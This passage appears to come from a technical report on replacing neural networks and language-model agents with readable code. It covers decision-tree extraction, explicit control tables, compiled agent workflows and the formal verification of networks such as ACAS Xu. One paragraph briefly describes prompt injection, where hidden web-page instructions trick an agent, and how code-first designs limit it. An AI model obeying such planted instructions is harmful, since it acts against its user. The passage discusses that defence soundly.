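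Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an example that amounts to a long corridor. The network goes left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. One imitator also goes left but misses the turn, so it gets no reward despite agreeing with the network at every step except one. Another imitator goes right, disagrees with the network almost everywhere, and collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. Fidelity, which measures only how often an imitator agrees with the network, ranks the first imitator far above the second.

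| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, though, the tree replaced only part of what the network did. The network played from screen images, while the tree needs the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another component must first extract from those images. *MAVIPER* (2022) later extended the method to several agents acting in the same environment.

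### The fault that a solver found

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses in the toy version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 time steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The tree's rules and the ball's motion are made of linear pieces, so the claim can be written as linear inequalities. Z3, a program that checks such formulas, then either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

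Z3 found that the tree could lose, although it had played perfectly in testing. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand, found a region of game states where the tree made a clearly bad move, and added a node at the top of the tree that makes a safer move there. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked, though that changes the game rather than the controller. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

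Extraction introduced this fault, even though the original network and the extracted program both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network has other faults, because they couldn't check it in the same way.

The other proofs were narrower. Atari Pong comes without equations for the ball's motion, so the team only measured how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. This took just under three seconds for each of five game positions. For comparison, they used Reluplex, a verification tool for networks, to check a second network trained on the same inputs as the tree. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. For cart-pole, the team used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a simplified model of the physics.

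The team also wanted to prove that the cart-pole controller was stable, meaning that the pole settles into its upright position. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the score had only rewarded keeping the pole above a certain height. The network had never learned to settle the pole, and the tree copied the network. Bastani and colleagues had to switch to a different teacher, a conventional control method with stability guarantees. They could then verify that the new tree was stable in a small region around the upright position.

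### Recovering an algorithm from a network's memory

VIPER uses a network's outputs but not its internal workings. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the algorithm inside a network and write it as Python code. Their long-term aim is provably safe AI (see the section on proofs).

The MIPS method uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in a "hidden state", a list of numbers. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then rewrites the network's weights in a standard form. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and training arrives at one more or less at random, so the raw weights tend to look like noise. MIPS also rounds weights that are very close to a whole number.

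Next, MIPS collects the hidden states from many inputs and groups them into clusters. If the clusters are tight, the network works as a finite-state machine, meaning it is always in one of a limited number of states, and a lookup table can list how each input changes the state. Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python template.

Binary addition shows how this works. The network receives one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found four clusters. Four clusters are enough to store two bits, and here the bits were the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With c and d as the incoming digits and b as the old carry, the printed program computes

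output = b XOR c XOR d, and new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

The XOR of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For 3 + 3, or 011 + 011 in binary, the program goes through these steps:

| Step | Digits | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the outputs from the last to the first gives 110, which is 6. People learn the same method at school.

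There are about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so one test batch covers at most 6% of them. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the learned adder works for any binary numbers. Readers can also see from the printed function that it returns only ten digits and drops any carry from the tenth, so 512 + 512 gives 0. Whether that is acceptable depends on the specification.

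MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given examples of each task and three attempts, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed. By subtraction, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo dates from early 2024 at the latest, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Michaud and colleagues made the comparison only to learn whether the two approaches complement each other.

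A more important limitation is that the 32 successes come from a test set that excluded every task the network hadn't learned perfectly. A bank's fraud detection network makes mistakes, and it may not contain a simple algorithm to extract. Even with perfect networks, MIPS failed on tasks as simple as keeping track of the largest number so far. In some failures, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle.

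The method also gets harder to apply as the number of bits grows. Three bits give eight clusters and 40,320 possible labellings, but four bits give about 21 trillion labellings, too many to try in practice. The largest hidden state any task needed had 81 numbers.

### Turning an optimiser into a table

Some search-based components can be converted exactly. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of a machine to calculate the best sequence of moves over the next few time steps, within limits such as the maximum power of a motor. It makes the first move and then solves the problem again. This works well but requires a fast processor and a reliable solver inside the product.

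Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed that if the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can solve the controller's optimization problem in advance for every possible state. The solution is a piecewise linear function, so a table of linear rules can replace the solver at run time.

A small invented example shows where the pieces come from. A tank is x litres above its target level, and a pump can add or remove up to 1 litre per minute. The controller picks the change u that minimises

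(x + u)² + u²,

so it wants to be near the target without pumping too hard. Without the limit on the pump, the best choice is u = −x/2. With it, the full solution is:

| Litres above target | Change in the next minute |
|---|---|
| Less than −2 | +1 |
| From −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| More than 2 | −1 |

In each row, the pump is at its upper limit, at neither limit or at its lower limit. Once the limits that apply are known, a linear formula gives the best move.

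*On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that every combination of limits may need its own rule, so the table grows quickly. If the controller plans three moves ahead, each move can be at either limit or neither, which allows up to 3³ = 27 combinations. Ten moves allow 59,049. Many combinations never occur in practice, but limits on the tank's level would add more.

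The table can outgrow a real chip's memory even if the controller plans only a few steps ahead. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) reports 13 regions (rows of the table) for a motor controller that plans two steps ahead and 59 for one that plans three. The three-step controller took up 92% of the chip's program memory, and longer plans didn't fit. Both controlled the motor about equally well. Engineers also can't easily predict the table's size. In a lecture example from Jones and Zeilinger's *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, changing a single tuning weight gave tables of 11, 39 or 315 regions for the same small system.

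According to *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000), the table inherits all the stability and performance properties of the original controller. It also inherits any errors in the model of the machine. *Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Bemporad, 2019) adds that engineers can calculate the maximum number of run-time iterations exactly beforehand. This matters in a brake or a motor, where a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. MathWorks' *Explicit MPC* warns that when there are many regions, finding the right one takes up most of the computing time and the table needs too much memory.

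Shrinking the table usually sacrifices some of that exactness. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) splits a problem with a chain of vehicles into small parts and stores 432 regions in 287 kB, however many vehicles there are, but the combined controller only approximates the best move. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) uses deep neural networks to store the control law compactly. Engineers who replace a search with explicit rules may therefore go on to replace the rules with a learned component, because the rules take too much space.

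### Programs found without a teacher

Other researchers search for a short program directly, without a network to copy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does this for factory scheduling, where each job passes through several machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. The paper's method, ProRL, produces a program that picks one of five such rules at each moment. One search changes the program's if-else structure, and another tunes the numbers in its conditions. Both score a program by the finishing time it achieves, much as AlphaEvolve scored Borg formulas in a simulator.

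One program that ProRL found first computes a weighted sum of five quantities, including the share of machines that are free. If the sum is above zero, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it gives priority to either the job with the fewest operations remaining or the shortest operation, depending on a second weighted sum.

The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on two groups of standard test problems.

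| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dispatching rule for each problem | 17.71% | 7.74% |
| Neural network that picks among the five rules | 16.96% | 7.06% |
| ProRL program | 9.14% | 1.02% |
| Best neural method that builds or improves schedules itself | 6.50% | 1.70% |
| CP-SAT, a conventional solver, with one hour | 0.02% | 3.90% |

On the large problems, the program beat even the solver, which had limited time. On the small ones, its schedules were about 9% longer than the solver's. The program also beat the network that picks rules, but this was a weak comparison because that network hardly improved on the best single rule. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which gave feedback only at the end of each schedule. A better-trained network might have done much better with the same five rules.

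ProRL also ran a separate search for each test problem, trying 10,000 schedules in about 22 minutes. The scores therefore don't show whether a program found for this week's orders would work next week. A search of 100 trials took under a minute and still reached 13.57% on the small problems, so a factory could repeat the search for new orders, but it would then have a new program to review each time.

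Hu and colleagues mention a 2025 method for financial trading that still uses a trained network. People outline a program, and the network helps an optimiser tune the program's numbers.

### Small enough to read or large enough to match

Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the gap between the best program of depth d and the best possible policy is at most a constant times c^d, where c is between 0 and 1. Each extra level therefore lowers this bound but makes the program harder to read.

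This trade-off can be steep, as it was in the Pong experiment. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score, both with VIPER and with DAGGER, an older method that treats all mistakes as equally serious.

| Score (from −21 to 21) | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

With VIPER, the last point takes six times as many nodes. The comparison with DAGGER shows that a better method can shift the whole trade-off between size and performance, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best balance.

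A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 questions. A person can follow any single decision through it, but could hardly say how it will behave in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that deep trees aren't interpretable because people can't carry out the computation themselves. But Bastani and colleagues' goal was verification, and a tree far too long for a person to read can still be useful for that because a solver can easily handle 384 questions.

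Programs of similar length can differ in how easy they are to read. Michaud and colleagues print two programs that add up the last five numbers in a list, each with five variables and about the same number of lines. One stores the last five numbers and adds them, which is easy to follow. The other, produced without fully simplifying the network's weights, starts from values such as 198, −11 and 483 and combines them in ways that take a good deal of algebra to understand.

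Programs can also be short because their building blocks contain much of the logic. ProRL's two-condition program uses three existing dispatching rules and five measurements of the factory, each of which is itself a small program. Someone who knows the factory may find the program easy to read, but its weighted sums are hard to picture. Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT write an explanation of it, which suggests that readers may want help with even two conditions.

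The trade-off is milder when the task is simple. The cart-pole tree gets a perfect score with one question and two answers, so the network was more complicated than the task required. A team can't know in advance whether this is true of its own network, but it could find out with little effort by extracting trees of several sizes and plotting their scores.

### The distance to a language model

The largest extracted program described here, the half-cheetah tree, has 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% below its network. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as that tree has nodes. This comparison is rough because nodes and parameters aren't equivalent. A language model also has to handle almost anything people write, while the tree takes only a short list of physical measurements.

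*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the extraction of finite-state machines from recurrent networks back to 1992. Research on larger models has mostly produced descriptions of their parts. By mid-2024, researchers could extract "features", internal patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, from models with billions of parameters. Other researchers have identified circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task. These findings can help people monitor or adjust a model, but a list of features can't be run in place of the model. Barez and colleagues count incompleteness, scale and the fidelity of stand-in models among the field's open problems.

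Nobody appears to have extracted a program that could replace a whole language model. Jaber and Jaber's AUTO, described earlier, turns the steps that language-model agents repeat identically into usable code and leaves the rest to the model. Replacing only those steps seems a more realistic goal for now, since it requires only a small part of the model's behaviour to be simple.

### Why high fidelity doesn't carry safety evidence across

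Suppose a network has controlled a machine safely for years, and a team extracts a program that agrees with it in 99.9% of recorded states. The network's safety record may not carry over to the program, because fidelity is an average over typical states, while a safety claim usually covers every state, including rare ones. The remaining 0.1% could be exactly the states in which a wrong move causes an accident. The toy Pong tree played perfectly in tests but failed in a corner case that the network handled.

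Small disagreements also add up over time. If the program differs from the network in 0.1% of steps, independently, only 37% of 1,000-step runs will contain no differences (0.999^1000). After the first difference, the machine may enter states that the network never reached, where the measured fidelity doesn't apply.

More testing helps only a little. If a team compares the program and the network on 10,000 random states and finds no disagreement, it can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of states. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second could still disagree with the network about twice a minute at that rate. The bound also applies only to states drawn in the same way as the test states.

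Proofs about an extracted tree don't carry over to the original network either. Z3 proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the network makes different moves in some states, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after those moves. If a company keeps its network in operation and shows an auditor a proof about an extracted tree, the proof applies to a component the company doesn't use.

Evidence transfers between the two components if they give the same output in every state. Explicit model predictive control guarantees this mathematically. A limit on how much their outputs differ can also be enough. If the program's steering angle is never more than one degree from the network's, and the vehicle stays safe with any error of up to one degree, then a proof for one covers the other. However, establishing that limit requires analysing the network over all its inputs, which extraction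 was supposed to avoid.

A program extracted from a network has no safety record of its own, so the team that extracts it should run it and collect new evidence. The team can use the network's safety record to choose which situations to test first.

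## Experiments replacing language-model agents with generated code

Nobody seems to have turned a whole language model into a readable program, but developers can have a model write a program for one job. An insurer that receives thousands of similar requests a month could have a language-model agent work out what to do with each one. With one-time generation, a model would write the code once, and the insurer would run the same tested code on every request, calling a model only for narrow steps, if at all. Experiments with this design show large savings on repetitive work but give less evidence about whether the decisions are right.

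### How much each design leaves to the model

Trooskens and colleagues have a language model write the code. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has experts write it instead, as a "blueprint" that a conventional program follows. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program for control but lets the model do more inside it.

| Design | Who writes the workflow | What the model does when the workflow runs |
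|---|---|---|
| Trooskens and colleagues | A language model, once, from a specification | Nothing, or fills in fixed fields |
| Qiu and colleagues | Experts, with help from AI tools | Limited tasks, such as summarising an error log |
| Qi and colleagues | Developers, though a model may later propose new functions | Reasons freely within each call and can pick among routes the program offers |

Qi and colleagues argue for code with the example of a small task: fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages every time, but an agent chooses its next action at every turn, so it may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes, but they still add up on a long enough task.

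The loop doesn't make the summaries right, though. Code prevents errors in the order of the steps but not errors within them.

Qi and colleagues write that the model can't alter the program's path, yet they let its answers determine which functions run next. Both can be true if the program lists the permitted paths and the model picks one. A model also picks the path in the stricter designs whenever the code branches on a value from that model.

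Qi and colleagues tested their design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, their agent completed 93.5% of browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks involving several applications and all of the operating-system tasks. The leaderboard lists the same model, with up to 100 steps, at 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. However, the team didn't rerun the leaderboard entries, and they report results only for the three kinds of task they designed their agent for.

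### Four checks before the code goes live

In the system that Trooskens and colleagues built, a user describes the workflow in a structured text file. Once the model has filled in a template, which already handles matters like database connections, the result goes through four checks:

1. Security: scanners look for known dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords.
2. Syntax: tools check that the code is well formed and uses the right types of data.
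3. Execution: the code runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment.
4. Accuracy: the system compares the outputs with a set of correct answers.

If a check fails, the model tries again with the error message in front of it.

The first experiment used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each task gives a request in ordinary language, and the system has to pick the right function and fill in its parameters. The generated code completed 384 tasks, or 96%. The other 16 programs returned wrong values without raising an error message, and the accuracy check stopped them before deployment.

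The accuracy check had an advantage here because the benchmark supplies the correct answers. If the same answers also determined the final score, every program that passed was bound to be rated fully reliable. An insurer would have to write its own correct answers, and the check couldn't catch errors in kinds of cases that those answers didn't cover.

Trooskens and colleagues also label the reliability result a "simulated ablation", and they tested one of their security checks only in simulation. Five of the nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, a company in this business. The model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, has stronger successors that might improve both the generated code and the agents it is compared with.

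### When the code pays for itself

Writing a program took the model 9,600 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per request, while the finished code used none. The number of requests at which the two approaches cost the same is therefore

9,600 ÷ 552 ≈ 17.4.

The direct model has used 9,384 tokens after 17 requests and 9,936 after 18, when its total first exceeds the code's. After 1,000 requests it has used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the code.

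This calculation assumes that one program serves all 1,000 requests. But the benchmark contains 400 different tasks, and the way Trooskens and colleagues count failures suggests that their system wrote a separate program for each. If so, it used about 3.8 million tokens to write the programs, while the model could have answered every task once using about 221,000 tokens. Generating code therefore saves tokens only when each program is reused many times.

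The savings from using code also depend on the price of the model. Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million requests a month would cost $22,000 with the model handling each one directly and $555 with code. Jaber and Jaber, by contrast, measured the cost of an agent that sorts support tickets at about $56 per million decisions. Even saving all of that wouldn't pay for a day of an engineer's time. Speed may matter more here, since the ticket agent took 0.9 seconds per decision, while the code in *Compiled AI* typically ran in 4.5 milliseconds.

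*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system in which agents handle unfamiliar problems, using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens on each. The system extracts workflows from the records of successful runs, so a company doesn't have to decide in advance which jobs repeat often enough to justify a workflow. Some of these workflows still call a model for one or two steps, using 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the rest run purely as code.

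But low cost alone isn't a reason to prefer readable code. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) generates practice conversations that follow a flowchart and trains a language model on them. The procedure ends up in the model's weights, where nobody can read it, and the paper still reports a roughly hundredfold cost saving.

### Invoices need a model to read them

The second experiment in *Compiled AI* used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors. Many of the invoices contained text-recognition errors. One version relied only on regular expressions, patterns that find text by its form, such as a number that follows the word "Total". Another used generated code to control the steps and called a model to read each field.

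| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Code with narrow model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds (median) |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Trooskens and colleagues describe the difference between the patterns and the model on key fields as an 80-point gap, but it is about 60 points by their figures. The patterns did worst on customer names (10.1%) and currency amounts (9.2%). They were only 15 points behind the direct model on line items, the rows that list each product. A company with a few regular suppliers could probably do better by writing patterns for each supplier's layout, which the experiment didn't test.

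The version with narrow calls matched the direct model on key fields and beat it on line items, so using code to control the steps did not reduce accuracy. But a model still read every invoice, and about one in ten needed repeated attempts. The slowest took three minutes, and these delays raised the mean time to 10.3 seconds.

### A wrong approval with a clean record

In the drug-approval example from *Compiled AI*, a language model fills in four fields from the patient's chart, and code then applies the coverage rule. The program printed in the paper also checks the blood-sugar value, one of the four fields, before applying the rule, and sends the case to a person if the value is not between 3 and 20. After applying the rule, it logs the decision and the version of the rule.

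Suppose a patient's chart includes the mother's type 2 diabetes, and the model records the diagnosis as the patient's own. The patient's blood-sugar value is a healthy 5.4, which passes the check. The code approves the drug and gives "Type 2 Diabetes Diagnosis" as the reason. An auditor who reruns the code on the same four fields will get the same approval. The coverage rule is right and the code applied it correctly, but the patient doesn't qualify.

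The printed log would make this hard to discover, because it contains only the decision and the version number, not the four fields or the sentence in the chart. The platform that runs the program may store the fields elsewhere. The blood-sugar check doesn't help either, because the coverage rule never uses that value. A check on body-mass index, which the specification asked for, would catch a value of 310 but not a 31 that should have been 21.

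An insurer could log the sentence the model used to fill in each field and have staff check the recorded values against a sample of charts. Trooskens and colleagues recommend monitoring such values in production, but they didn't measure how often the model misreads charts over long use.

### What the blueprints achieved

Qiu and colleagues first tested their design on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow written policies, such as which tickets it may refund. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blueprint agent completed 77.0% of the retail tasks and 56.0% of the airline tasks, compared with 69.2% and 46.0% when the same model chose its own actions. The paper reports an average gain of 10.1 points, but the gains calculated from these figures average 8.9.

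They also added the parts of their design one at a time. The coded workflow alone, which fixes the order of steps, raised the average by 1.1 points. Adding a coded step that makes the model check its proposed action against the rules raised it by another 11.7. These figures are doubtful because the first two rows of the table match scores they report elsewhere for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but they state that every row used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

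A later version of the paper uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips. The blueprint agent's plans passed 35.56% of the time, against 18.00% for another system using the same model. Its plans broke commonsense constraints, such as taking a sensible route, 11 times, compared with 275 for the other system. But they broke hard constraints, such as the traveller's budget, 336 times, compared with 265. Total violations were about 36% lower. Qiu and colleagues report a 96% reduction in constraint violations, but that figure counts only commonsense constraints.

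The most useful evidence from Qiu and colleagues may come from two workflows that diagnose software faults at their company. In one, unsafe actions fell from six a quarter to none. In the other, false alarms fell from about 30% of tickets to 8%. They attribute these improvements to checks in the code that stop the workflow when evidence is missing, for example when no recent change to the software could explain a crash. When they removed these checks, the model invented causes. The figures are rounded internal ones rather than results from a controlled experiment, but the paper's claims are modest. It says the fixed structure makes failures debuggable but does not make the model more accurate.

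Writing the workflows also exposed problems in the specifications. Over 90% of 53 workflows passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue between a person and an AI assistant. Some of the others failed because the company's rules contradicted each other, so the rules' owner had to resolve the conflict first. An agent might have followed one rule in some cases and the other in similar cases without anyone noticing.

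### How much agents vary on identical inputs

Salesforce complained that identical requests took different routes through its agents. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) has since measured this kind of variation by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the order in which models used tools scored 0.87 on average, and the details they passed to those tools scored 0.69. Vague requests lowered both scores.

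The agents completed 77.1% of the runs correctly. They got 90.2% of runs right on tasks where they used nearly the same sequence of tools each time, and 61.2% on tasks where the sequence varied more. Variation in the details of the tool calls didn't predict failure, probably because many differences were as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice".

Such differences matter more in medicine. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 simulated hospital tasks. With a common setting for randomness, the larger model ordered a test or treatment in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. It placed an order in only some of the runs on 26 of these tasks, and recorded a different code, value or dose on 28. On 22 of the 43, every run failed the benchmark, so the scores didn't show the variation.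 Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the rates don't generalise, and both models were far weaker than the best ones available.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released over two years and found that reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved much less than accuracy.

Making the model always choose the most likely next word can also remove the variation. With this setting, Bellibatlu and colleagues could reproduce their runs exactly. But when Trooskens and colleagues used a similar setting on a commercial service, only 95% of outputs were reproducible, compared with 100% for their code.

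### Being wrong the same way every time

Determinism and correctness are separate properties. Rabanser and colleagues make this explicit in their measure of consistent outcomes. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the consistency is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The hospital experiment came close to the case of an agent that always fails. At a setting with very little randomness, the smaller model repeated its orders exactly on 17 of the 20 tasks where it ordered anything, yet passed only 31% of all its runs.

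Generated code can repeat the same error in every similar case. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 coverage requests a month, and an agent gets a random 1% of them wrong. The 100 errors affect all kinds of patients, and someone who applies again will probably get the right answer. If the insurer switches to code that lacks a rule needed for 1% of patients, it still makes 100 errors a month, but they all affect the same kind of patient, and applying again doesn't help.

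The code's errors are easier to repair once somebody finds them, because the insurer can add the missing condition, search its records for everyone affected and know that the error won't return by chance. But these errors may be harder to find. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses disagreement between repeated runs as a warning that an agent is likely to be wrong, so that the agent can decline to answer. Code that gives the same wrong answer every time produces no such warning, so staff have to notice the error by comparing decisions with an outside standard, such as appeals or a second reading of the chart.

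### Faults in code that models write

Replacing an agent with code prevents some attacks. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into doing something its user didn't ask for. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, only 11 runs called a language model, so website content could reach a model only in those runs. In those runs, the model had no tools and could only return a value to the program.

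But generated code can contain ordinary security flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the software should do without mentioning security. For example, a program that imports documents has to unpack archives, and a careless version lets a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and then whether it withstood attacks.

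The six coding agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. These rates can't be applied to generated code in general, because Wu and colleagues picked tasks where programmers had already made a security mistake and favoured the harder ones. Many of the tasks were also longer than the 20 to 50 lines that the model writes in *Compiled AI*. Shorter code may not be safer, though, because the agents' code was less likely to work on larger tasks but no less secure.

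The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record. The specification is partly at fault, and a better one might prevent some of these flaws. But *SecureForge* (2026) finds that leading models write insecure code even when users ask for secure code, so a better specification wouldn't prevent all of them.

Templates help if they are sound. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks next to secure or insecure existing code and found that they copied the flaws in that code. Prompts reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When asked to review their own work, the agents often recognised the flaws, so a separate review is worth the small extra effort.

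The automatic security check in *Compiled AI* missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs. Human reviewers have to catch what such checks miss, unless developers can prove the code safe. Generated code can also be harder to read. Trooskens and colleagues report an average of 23.8 independent routes through their generated code for a reviewer to check, about three times the average of 8 for code written by people.

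## What can be proved about code and about neural networks

A proof could rule out flaws that automatic scanners and human reviewers miss in generated code. However, no general method can verify every program, and computers have proved useful properties of small neural networks. Engineers often prefer code because they believe they can verify it but not neural networks, which oversimplifies the difference. The size of the component, the meaning of its inputs and whether anyone can write down what it must do usually matter more than whether it is code or a network.

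### What no procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever releases €50,000. An engineer could take any program that handles no money and add a final line that releases €50,000. The checker's answer would then show whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

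The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to prove things about, for example by avoiding loops that might run forever.

A fixed neural network that processes each input once always finishes, which makes it easier to analyse in principle. Its most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. Consider a network with one input x, two such units and the output

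max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

If x is positive, the first unit passes it on and the second gives 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the output is again x. These two cases are enough to prove that the output equals the input for infinitely many inputs, because the network is a linear formula in each case.

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network.

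Explicit code has the same difficulty. The standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can ever be true, and a short program can contain such a formula. In theory, loop-free code with simple conditions is therefore no easier to verify than a ReLU network. Programs with unlimited loops and memory, including those that keep calling a network, are harder to verify than either.

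### A collision table compressed into networks

The best-known test case for network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advice.

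The designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table needed over 2 GB of memory, and engineers worried that certified aircraft electronics couldn't hold it. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table, so a learned component replaced an explicit one. The final version has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, which together fit in 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

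Simulations can't cover every combination of distance, angle and speed, so Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool that searches for an input that violates a stated property. It starts with trial values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only after repairing that unit several times. In many runs, doing this for about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest.

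The table shows seven of the ten properties they tested. Each piece of advice gets a score, and the lowest score wins.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Held on all | 11 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
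| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

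The other three properties held on the one network tested for each, after between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The researchers judged the failure on 35 networks, where "clear of conflict" got the worst score, to be acceptable. Those networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strict. The failure after a weak left turn was a real fault, because the network's output didn't match the table there, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Katz and colleagues also warn that their tool uses rounded arithmetic, so even its positive results fall slightly short of full proofs.

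Verification has since become much faster. An annual competition includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, each pairing a property with a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### The same table as exact code

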